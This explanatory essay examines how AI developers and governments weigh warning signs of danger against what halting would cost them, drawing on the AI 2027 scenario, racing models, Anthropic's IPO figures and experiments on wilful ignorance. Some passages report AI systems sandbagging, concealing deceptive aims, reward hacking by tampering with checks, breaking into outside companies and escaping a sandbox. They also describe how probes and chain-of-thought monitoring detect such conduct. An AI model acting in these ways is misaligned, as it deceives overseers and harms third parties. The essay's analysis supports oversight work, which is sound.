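# How AI companies and governments treat warning signs of danger when stopping would cost them power

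## What counts as a warning sign, and who decides what to do about it?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, look for signs that those models are dangerous. Sometimes they find them, and somebody has to decide whether to carry on. The people who decide often have money, position or national advantage at stake, and the worry is that this leads them to explain away, ignore or withhold the evidence.

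*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (April 2025), is a well-known fictional account of such a decision. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it comes to depend on its newest model, Agent-4, for its research. In September 2027, monitoring shows that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research tasks, as if the model had been holding back. Probes that read its internal activity keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, but the probes also raise false alarms, and the company can't rule out that every flag is one. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor, but a Chinese rival is two months behind.

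A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and the US government sets up a committee of company leaders and officials. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of the model. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away the American lead. The chief executive "feigns neutrality" and offers a compromise of continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI systems kill everyone. In the other, two members change sides, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and people stay in control.

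The scenario is fictional, so it is not evidence of how real executives behave. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they call the result one of many possible futures. They are also not neutral, since they think the vote to slow down was the better choice (though they do not recommend that ending as a plan). The group behind the scenario has since proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The scenario is useful because it shows a plausible difficulty, in which nobody on the committee has proof and most members have something to lose.

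### Four kinds of evidence

The committee fears misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It has a set of warning signs to consider. A warning sign is evidence, short of a catastrophe, that an AI system is or may soon be dangerous. It can be a test result, misbehaviour during training or testing, a real incident, or a concern raised by staff.

Test results are the most clear-cut warning signs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. Like many warning signs, these results did not show that the models were dangerous, only that the danger could not be ruled out.

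Staff come across misbehaviour during training or testing without having set out to measure it. A common form is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write code that passes a set of checks might tamper with the checks. *AI 2027* notes that OpenAI researchers caught models hacking the grading system in a frontier training run, partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers read the chain of thought to look for bad intent, but this helps only while the model reasons in words. The fictional Agent-4 reasons in a numerical code that people cannot read, so its overseers fall back on probes.

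Both kinds of evidence are weaker when a model can tell it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave differently in the test than it does elsewhere, so a clean result doesn't establish that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluation awareness has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Some warning signs are real incidents with victims. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI startup, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. By mid-September Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had also broken into outside organisations, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Those three cases all began as tests, so tests and incidents are less separate than the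 categories suggest.

Among warning signs, concerns raised by staff vary most in their value as evidence. KTVU reports that on September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns. Those researchers were talking about a particular system they had worked with. In the statement "Pacing the Frontier", by contrast, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The statement is decent evidence of what insiders fear in general, but it provides little evidence about whether any one model is dangerous.

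### Who can order a halt

A halt is a decision to stop or delay a model's training, internal use or release because of risk. What it covers matters about as much as who orders it. Blocking a release keeps a model from customers but doesn't stop internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of the model before or without public release. The committee in *AI 2027* votes only on internal deployment because the public has no access to Agent-4. Internal use carries its own risk because a company can use a model to help build its successor. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for that purpose, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

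The chief executive can move fastest. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had paused its frontier training that August in response to a warning sign: an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

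A board of directors can overrule or replace a chief executive, and it can hand safety questions to a committee of its members. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But directors depend heavily on what management shows them. *AI 2027* compares employees who can barely follow what their AI systems are doing to a company's board.

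UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei has proposed a US law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, and would require companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use. In the AI Futures Project's story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the US President makes the decision instead of a company. The test results on the AI Agent-4 are ambiguous, but officials judge it more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders it shut down at the risk of losing the race to China. Giving the decision to a government replaces a commercial stake with a national one, so the decider still has something to lose by stopping.

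Safety frameworks and safety cases can both shape the decision in advance. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, and some companies have loosened theirs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Requiring one shifts the burden of proof. The fictional committee asks whether anyone has shown that Agent-4 is misaligned. If it had required a safety case, someone would have had to show that Agent-4 was safe, and the same evidence would not have been enough.

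### Where the stakes can enter

Responding to a danger involves four steps: looking for evidence, interpreting it, acting on it and telling others. A leader's interests could distort any of them.

Looking for warning signs takes staff time and can only bring trouble. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past evaluation runs, KTVU reports. A company that never runs such a review has no findings to interpret or hide, so failures at this step are the hardest for an outsider to notice. Failures of interpretation leave more evidence, because somebody has to say why the flags are false alarms. At the third step, a leader may accept the evidence and still pick the mildest available response, as OpenBrain's chief executive does with his compromise. The fourth step is telling the board, regulators, the public and anyone the model has harmed.

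Some arithmetic helps to distinguish decisions about warning signs that go wrong from honest ones that only look wrong. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that continuing leads to a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the loss from halting. If a halt would prevent the disaster, the expected loss is *p* × *L* from continuing and *C* from halting, so halting is better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the disaster would be a thousand times as bad as the halt, halting is better when the probability of disaster is above one in a thousand.

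What a company or government would lose by halting belongs in *C* and has no bearing on *p*. People rationalise when they let that loss influence *p* anyway. They judge the evidence unevenly, reach the conclusion that suits their interests, and sincerely believe the low number. To conceal is to knowingly keep evidence from people who have a claim to it, such as a board, a regulator or a company that the model broke into. Someone who conceals may privately have an accurate *p*.

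A leader can also accept a risk openly, by saying roughly how likely the danger is and arguing that what would be lost by stopping justifies taking the risk. Amodei does part of this. KTVU reports that in the essay announcing the delay, he rejected a full stop because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great and because he thinks safe AI is possible. The first two reasons concern what would be lost by stopping, and anyone can dispute them. The third is a judgement about how likely the danger is, but he gives no figure for it.

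People may also judge the same evidence by the same standard and still arrive at different probabilities. *AI 2027* describes alignment research as a field with no settled standards, where for years it has been easy to find at least one expert who will call almost anything safe. If that is right, honest disagreement should be common, but a leader who is rationalising will also always be able to find an expert who agrees.

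*AI 2027* is a story, so it can report what its characters think. Some of its leaders are "all-too-easily convinced" by quick fixes, and others dream of seizing power but tell themselves that they are only stopping somebody worse. An investigator has to infer what real leaders think from the evidence they leave behind.

Internal messages are the best evidence for telling concealment from rationalising or honest disagreement. If executives wrote to each other that a model was dangerous while assuring the board that it was fine, they were concealing the danger. If they were just as confident in private as in public, concealment is much less likely, but they may have been rationalising or honestly disagreeing.

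To tell those two apart, one can compare the proof that leaders demanded for bad news with the proof they accepted for good news. The fictional leaders demand more for bad news. In one ending a few patches reassure them, and in the other they shut Agent-4 down only on evidence that, according to a footnote, would have been far more than enough for most people. A leader who sincerely expects a halt to be ruinous can reasonably want strong evidence before acting, so the sign to look for is a double standard in what leaders believe, such as citing a test when the model passes and calling the same test unreliable when it fails. It also helps to know whether people with no stake in the outcome are divided in the same way. But people who think the technology is safe are probably more willing to work at an AI company, so a gap between insiders and outsiders does not prove that anyone changed their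 mind because of the money.

When a company discloses an incident only after outsiders expose it, that is weak evidence of concealment. Google's models broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. Google could have been concealing the break-ins, but it could also have learned of them late or still been investigating. In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the intrusion first and OpenAI later traced it to its own AI, which is also consistent with OpenAI not having known. Settling such cases requires the date when somebody inside the company first knew, which is in company records. One proposal for finding it is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff. In his essay, Amodei calls for a law requiring them,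 UA.News reports.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

Whoever decides can err by halting work on a safe system or by continuing work on an unsafe one. Policymakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma," in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

A needless halt first hurts the company, its investors and its staff, and it does so quickly. OpenAI said that its September pause, which began after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet, hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard. Customers lose whatever the model would have done for them. If the rival who catches up is a hostile state, the whole country may suffer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that many executives and researchers now see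 a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and that they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everybody at once.

Other people bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A developer's hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk it creates that falls on everyone else. If a company would bear only a tenth of the loss *L* but the whole burden of halting, the probability of danger at which halting is in the company's interest is ten times the probability at which it is in society's. Leaders can suffer the worst outcomes too, as in the ending where the committee votes to continue and its members die along with everyone else.

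The two errors also differ in how visible they are. A halt that prevented a disaster can look the same afterward as a needless one, so a leader who stopped for good reason may never be able to prove it. Sometimes a halt does produce proof. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, investigators question isolated, frozen copies of Agent-4, and the copies tell contradictory lies because they can't coordinate their stories. That is enough to get the model shut down, but by December, two months after the vote, OpenBrain has lost its lead because it decided to slow down.

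## What do leaders lose by stopping, and when is it rational for them to continue?

Most figures on what a company's leaders would lose by stopping are private, but Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made some of them public.

### What a halt costs

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each. On November 19 they opened at $111.50 and slipped to around $99, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of it. Reuters calculated that their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the $83 price, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a halt cut that price by a tenth, they would lose about $15 billion on paper, though nobody knows how much a halt would move the price.

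Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 30, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, as Moran reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). If the company stopped training, it wouldn't lose this revenue at once, because it could keep selling its existing models, but customers might leave for a better one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter growth at "only" 45% over three months and links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'.

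Anthropic also owes money for computing power whether or not it trains anything. Published totals for these commitments run from $475 billion, in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, to nearly $900 billion in The Korea Times, perhaps because they count different contracts. Anthropic can't cancel most of the $475 billion. If it paused training, it could use the chips to serve customers instead, but if a halt took a major model off the market, it would lose income while still owing the money. Even so, it could survive a long halt, because it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised about $79 billion more from its listing. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times'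 *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Amodei is also hard to sack. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder business, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. The law requires the company to balance profit against a stated public benefit. Outside shareholders therefore can't easily punish him for a halt, and he couldn't fairly say that they had forced him to carry on. A chief executive without this protection could also lose her job by stopping.

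A company that halts development can lose staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and many own shares that a halt could devalue. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models can also move to a rival that is still building them. But a company can also lose staff by refusing to halt. Tan (2026) notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that several prominent safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 because, they said, commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

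Stopping could also weaken a company's position against its rivals. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have its AI systems improve their own successors, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. If progress compounds in this way, a company that pauses for a few months could lose far more than a few months' sales.

Leaders who stop can also lose influence over how the world governs AI. This influence is harder to value, and leaders can be sincere when they give it as a reason to continue. A developer can only study the most dangerous systems if it has them, and politicians and rival executives listen to its leaders because they run one of the top companies. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. They probably wouldn't have done so for the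 head of a company that had dropped out. If a careful company stops, the others carry on, and the remaining developers are less careful on average. According to Tan, Amodei has similarly argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, Tan points out that Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified their own companies' speed in much the same way, and the three companies can't each be safer than the other two. Second, if a company can do good only at the frontier, any halt long enough to lose its place there looks like a mistake, whatever the warning sign.

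### A rule for stopping

The arithmetic in the previous section assumed that a halt would prevent the disaster. When rivals are close behind, one company's halt may remove only some of the risk. Its leader may also count only her own losses. Let *d* be the amount by which her halt lowers the probability of catastrophe, *l* her own loss in a catastrophe, and *c* what she gives up by halting. She halts only if *d* × *l* is greater than *c*, which means her loss in a catastrophe must be more than 1/*d* times what she gives up.

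Suppose a leader faces a 10% total risk of catastrophe, and halting would remove all of it. She stops if she would lose more than 10 times as much in a catastrophe as she would by halting. Now suppose rivals will continue, so her halt removes only 2 of the 10 percentage points. The threshold rises to 50 times. A leader who expects to lose 20 times as much in a catastrophe would halt in the first case and continue in the second.

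This result doesn't depend on bias. The leader thinks the risk is 10% in both cases, and she could tell her board so. An outsider who sees her continue can't conclude that she has talked herself out of believing in the danger.

Her decision can still be terrible for everyone else. Suppose she would lose 1 unit by halting and 20 in a catastrophe, and the rest of the world would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. If halting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, that reduction is worth 0.4 to her, which is less than she would lose by halting, so she continues. She doesn't count the hazard externality, which is the 200 that the same reduction is worth to everyone else.

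Under this rule, some warning signs should move a leader more than others. Suppose a new test doubles the estimated total risk from 10% to 20%. If the test exposed a weakness that all frontier models share, and her halt would still remove only a fifth of the risk, then stopping lowers the risk by 4 points and the multiple is 25. The leader above, at 20, still continues. If the test instead found a fault in her own model, her halt might remove the 10 new points as well as the original 2. The multiple would then drop to just over 8, and she would stop.

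A leader who believes the argument about careful companies may even think *d* is negative. If stopping lets a more reckless rival get there first, then stopping raises the risk, and no loss is large enough to make her stop.

### Racing against a common rule

So a great deal depends on how much one company's halt achieves. The economist Gan (2026) tries to quantify this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three equal companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

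A company with a higher share arrives earlier and has better odds of winning a commercial prize. But safety knowledge has less time to build up, so each new level of capability is more dangerous when the company reaches it. A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the business of all three. Each company cares only about its own business, so it counts only a third of the damage its speed may do to the industry.

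Gan then works out how much safety a month of delay has to buy before a company will accept it. Under a common rule that binds everyone, the companies would jointly accept another month if it lowered the accumulated hazard by 0.0025, which is simply the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A racing company demands

*N* × *r* + *k* × (*N* − 1) × *w*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* the discount rate, *k* how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *w* the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With Gan's numbers this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 is the ordinary discounting, 0.005 is the hazard externality and 0.075 is the contest for the prize.

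The racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that maximises their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. That rule takes no account of the public, so racing leaves the companies worse off even by their own selfish standards.

However, Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. The model's own contribution is the contrast between racing and the common rule. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and a racing company requires about 7 times as much safety per month of delay as the rule does. The 69 months depend on companies cutting research to 0.06% of their computing, almost a standstill.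 If the rule can delay arrival by at most a year, the risk falls only from 75% to 47%.

If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals also slow somewhat, from 50% of their computing to 35%. The risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57%, compared with a fall of 69 points under the common rule. An 18-point reduction is enormous by ordinary standards, and a person who expected to die in the catastrophe might well slow down to get it. But a company in this model can lose only its business, so its loss in a catastrophe is never many times what it gives up by slowing down.

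Gan's result also depends on safety research making AI safer over time. In his calibration, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Without that effect, companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following the common rule. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on the same condition. He wrote in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

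In this version, most of the pressure to move fast comes from the prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each company still ignored the harm to the others, the risk would be 12%. If each company counted all the harm its speed does to the industry but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. In the version that starts from 25%, the ignored harm matters more on average than the competition for the prize. In both versions, an agreement that doesn't limit speed does little about the race. Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge from September 2026.

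### Would a small disaster slow the race?

Tan writes about a race between two states or companies to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the mental work people can), in which whoever deploys first takes everything. Tan argues that a limited disaster may not make the competitors more cautious, though many people expect it would.

Deploying costs an investment *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and the winner gets a prize *V*. Otherwise both sides suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. Going first is therefore worth

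*q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *D* − *I*

and letting the rival go first is worth

−(1 − *q*) × *D*

because the loser gets no prize and suffers the same disaster. The difference between the two is *q* × *V* − *I*. The disaster has cancelled out, so its size has no effect on who deploys or when.

If *I* = 9, *q* = 0.9 and *D* = 900, each side will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 10. But counting the deployer's own share of the disaster, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 110. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 210 and leaves the lower limit at 10.

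In Tan's analysis, a limited disaster raises everyone's estimate of *D*, so it changes nothing by itself. It can even speed things up if each side thinks its own system is safer than the rival's. Suppose that each puts its own chance of a safe system at 0.9 and the rival's at 0.895. Each then has an added reason to go first, which is to keep out the system it considers less safe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it lowers the trigger from 10 to 5. If a scare then doubles *D*, the trigger falls to zero, so under these beliefs the people most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry.

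The algebra is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same odds of disaster. That makes *d* zero in the rule above, so no finite loss will make a leader stop. In Tan's model, a scare also changes people's view of how bad a disaster would be, whereas a failed safety test mostly changes their view of how likely one is. If *q* fell from 0.9 to 0.45, the trigger would rise from 10 to 20, which adds some restraint, but very little when deploying would only be worth it above 1,120.

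Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) agree with Tan that companies might race towards something they expect to be bad for them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, they find that firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms watch each other and can speed up, slow down or resume at any time. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. The leading firm can therefore limit the danger by pausing, because the danger then stops growing until its rival overtakes it.

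Whether steady racing or lasting restraint is stable depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*) × (*a* − *b*), only racing is stable. When it is above (1 − *g*) × *a*, only restraint is stable, because the leader in an all-out race would gain from pausing for a while even if its rival never did. In between, both are stable. Here *g* is how fast safety advances compared with top racing speed, *a* is how quickly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and *b* is how quickly they shrink with its rival's.

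In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.9, and *g* = 0.5, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, which puts the lines at 0.5 and 1. If two firms start level, each earns 0.40 times its starting profit when both go at the pace of safety, and about 0.345 times when both race. But a leader who slows down while her rival races earns 0.3396, instead of the 0.3448 she would earn by racing too. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make her race if she expects her rival to, even though her view of the danger hasn't changed.

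When the hazard is in the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects the other to start racing if it breaks away. This only works if each can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their newest models for a time before release. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before anyone reacts. In the middle range, firms keep holding back only if the delay is short enough, while at high hazard they hold back however long it is. Secret internal deployment is therefore a problem even when nothing goes wrong with the model, because rivals who can't rule it out have less reason to hold back.

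If Fudenberg and Koh are closer to the truth than Tan, a warning sign that convinced both firms could lead them to hold back instead of racing. They disagree with Tan about whether a rival would respond to a halt, and whether it could do so in time. Fudenberg and Koh may be too hopeful in assuming that firms know where the safety threshold is and agree on the hazard beyond it, since real companies know neither.

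### Warnings between rivals

Companies struggle to agree about the danger when each gains if the other becomes alarmed. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes two labs that each have a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

Both labs fall into what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap". Because they fear losing their place in the race, they set their risk thresholds for acting too high, so even compelling warnings fail to trigger joint action. This is the same decision rule, with a high multiple adopted as a standing policy. To outsiders, such a lab would seem to be ignoring evidence, although it might have read the evidence correctly and found that the risk was below its threshold.

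The paper's other result is that a lab that selects its evidence to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in anything it shares. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious danger, and that a rival would certainly warn it if the danger were real. If the rival would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no danger, a warning raises the lab's estimate to about 69%. If the lab suspects that the rival would raise a false alarm half the time to slow it down, the same warning raises the estimate to only about 18%. A lab that dismisses the warning may be reasoning soundly about a source it has reason to distrust.

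According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. More forceful language doesn't make it more credible, so a company that wants to be believed would do better to share its test for others to run, though this may reveal something useful about its model.

### Leaders' own lives and reputations

Leaders would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else, but the models mostly leave this out. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a company loses only its future profits in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh say that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the wider harm. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

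Any explanation that relies on greed has a serious problem. Anthropic's co-founders hold about $21 billion each on average. A founder who lost half of that would still have more than $10 billion, and it is hard to believe she would accept a one in fifty chance of death to avoid that loss. If she thought stopping would reduce the risk by even 2 percentage points, the decision rule implies that she should probably stop for her own sake.

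A leader who accepts that the risk is 10% and carries on most likely believes something else as well. She may think that her halt would change almost nothing, or that a rival's system would be worse. She may care more about what AI could achieve than about her own safety. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that later became curable, has spoken of AI speeding up medical progress. Any of these beliefs could be right, but they are also convenient. "The others would carry on anyway" is especially hard to check, because unless she halts, nobody finds out how rivals would have responded. A leader can rationalise about *d*, the difference her halt would make to the risk, just as easily as about the total risk, while still sounding frank about the danger.

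Reputation might also make caution profitable. Customers and governments want AI they can trust, and Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. Warnings of danger don't seem to deter investors. The S-1 has 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and Amodei had called for slower development two months before the listing. The shares still sold above the expected range of $70 to $78.

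But those investors were rewarding talk about caution. Thezvi reads the S-1 as making clear that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The listing also came 11 days before Amodei announced the delay in pre-training, so it is poor evidence of how investors would price an actual halt. Concern for reputation influences companies most when outsiders can see what they do. A company that finds a fault, quietly retrains the model and loses two months gets little credit, while a company that misses or hides the fault suffers only if somebody finds out. Concern for reputation is therefore sometimes a reason to conceal faults.

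### Profiting from danger

Companies can be suspected of exaggerating danger as well as hiding it, because alarm can benefit them. Claiming that a product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. Alarm can also bring in rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers can't. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics of the calls for slower development who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits. A company can also gain the lead by frightening a rival into stopping.

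Anthropic's S-1 is weaker evidence than it looks that talk of extinction sells shares. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Readers also disagree about how much the S-1 emphasizes existential risk. The New Republic refers to its "repeated mention" of the subject, while thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions it only briefly and plays it down to seem like a normal business. If talk of extinction sold shares, a company would probably feature it more prominently in a document written for investors.

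A company's incentives depend on the kind of danger. It can gain from saying that AI in general may become catastrophic some day, since this makes its technology sound powerful and commits it to nothing. It usually loses by saying that its own current model failed a test or broke into somebody's network, because that can lead to lawsuits and regulation and worry customers. Moran reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company could therefore exaggerate the long-term danger of AI while playing down problems with its current models.

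That is a reason to give specific admissions more weight than general alarm. When OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, it exposed itself to blame for harming a named victim. Such an admission can also advertise the model's hacking ability, but a company that only wanted the advertisement could have staged a demonstration without a victim.

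## Does having power or money at stake distort how people judge risk?

The models of racing AI companies assume that leaders see the danger clearly and weigh it against what they would lose by stopping. Real leaders might not see it clearly, because what they stand to lose could influence what they believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and rationalising about a warning sign is one example. Experiments can detect motivated reasoning better than case histories, because the experimenter knows the facts and can give the same problem to people with and without a stake in the answer. But most participants are students or online volunteers playing for a few dollars.

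### Choosing not to know

A leader can keep bad news from affecting a decision by never learning it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, designed what became the standard test of this. One participant, the "dictator", chooses between option A, which pays the dictator $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which pays each of them $5. When dictators could see all the payoffs, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar, according to Spiekermann (2013), *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*.

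In a second version, the dictator still gets $6 from A and $5 from B, but doesn't know what the stranger gets. There is a 50% chance that the stranger's payoffs are the same as before. Otherwise they are swapped, so A is better for both. The dictator can find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44% didn't click, and 86% of those people took A. Among the dictators who clicked and learned that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25% took A.

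In cases where the interests really did conflict, the share of fair choices fell from 74% in the first version to 37% in the version that gave dictators the option of not knowing. This drop is better evidence that ignorance made people selfish than the gap between 86% and 25%, because the people who clicked may have been more generous to begin with.

A leader deciding whether to commission a safety test is in a similar position, since a bad result would oblige her to do something expensive. Some leaders still look for problems, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its past evaluation runs.

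One objection to the original experiment is that clicking takes a little effort and delays the payout, so dictators might have been lazy or impatient. Larson and Capra (2009) addressed this in a comment. Their dictators had to open one of two folders, marked to reveal the stranger's payoffs or not to reveal them, so both choices took the same effort. The experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About half (53%) still chose not to know, and the share of fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. However, only 27 of the 54 students were dictators, and they were spread over three versions of the game, so each percentage is based on very few people.

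*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. When people could easily learn how their choice affected others, 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically, which is less than half the drop in the original experiment.

The rate of avoidance also varies a lot. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compared 14 studies that used the original game and found rates from 16% to 73%, with 45% overall. People avoid information more when they are short of time, when the information costs more, and when being fair would cost them more. In one experiment by Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to know, and was lowest when they would see the information unless they declined it.

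Not all of this ignorance is deliberate. Grossman and Hua think inattention and poor memory may explain a sizeable part of it. But people readily look when they won't have to give anything up whatever they learn, and laziness alone doesn't easily explain that. The effect also doesn't appear in some settings, including Norwegian samples and some experiments on donations and trust. Regner (2016) describes an experiment in which van der Weele and colleagues gave people a similar excuse when they were deciding how to treat someone who had just trusted them, and the excuse made no difference. An executive may therefore be more honest with a board that has personally trusted her than with a public she will never meet.

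Researchers disagree about why people do this. Dana and colleagues suggested that many people want to look fair, possibly to themselves, more than they want to be fair. Spiekermann and Weiss proposed another possibility, that some people sincerely think they have to make a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. Many AI leaders could similarly say that they would stop if they had proof, but someone who follows that rule also has a reason not to look for proof.

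In *What's moral wiggle room?*, Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody had turned the idea into a precise theory, so different studies were testing different things. They separate three possible causes: fear of looking bad, a belief that selfishness is more acceptable in unclear situations, and the expectation of guilt. They also argue that one of the original treatments tested something else. In that treatment, several dictators decided together, and the stranger got the fair payment if any one of them chose it. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues think people were more selfish there because each could leave the fair choice to somebody else. Members of a committee deciding whether to halt could do the same, although one vote is usually not enough to cause a halt.

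### Judging in one's own favour

People who do look at the evidence can still judge it by a standard that suits them. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist Konow (2000) that separates this from greed. Participants worked in pairs, each stuffing ten letters into envelopes, and one member of each pair, the "dictator", divided their joint earnings. Konow credited dictators with 55 to 75 cents per letter and their partners with only 25 to 45 cents, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. Both had done the same work, so the obvious fair split was equal, but dictators kept 59% on average.

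Konow then surprised the dictators with a second task, dividing money between two strangers whose credits exactly matched those of the first pair. The dictators had nothing to gain this time, but on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher credits. After Konow set aside people whose choices didn't fit the theory, 39% showed this bias. A control group that did only the second task split the money equally.

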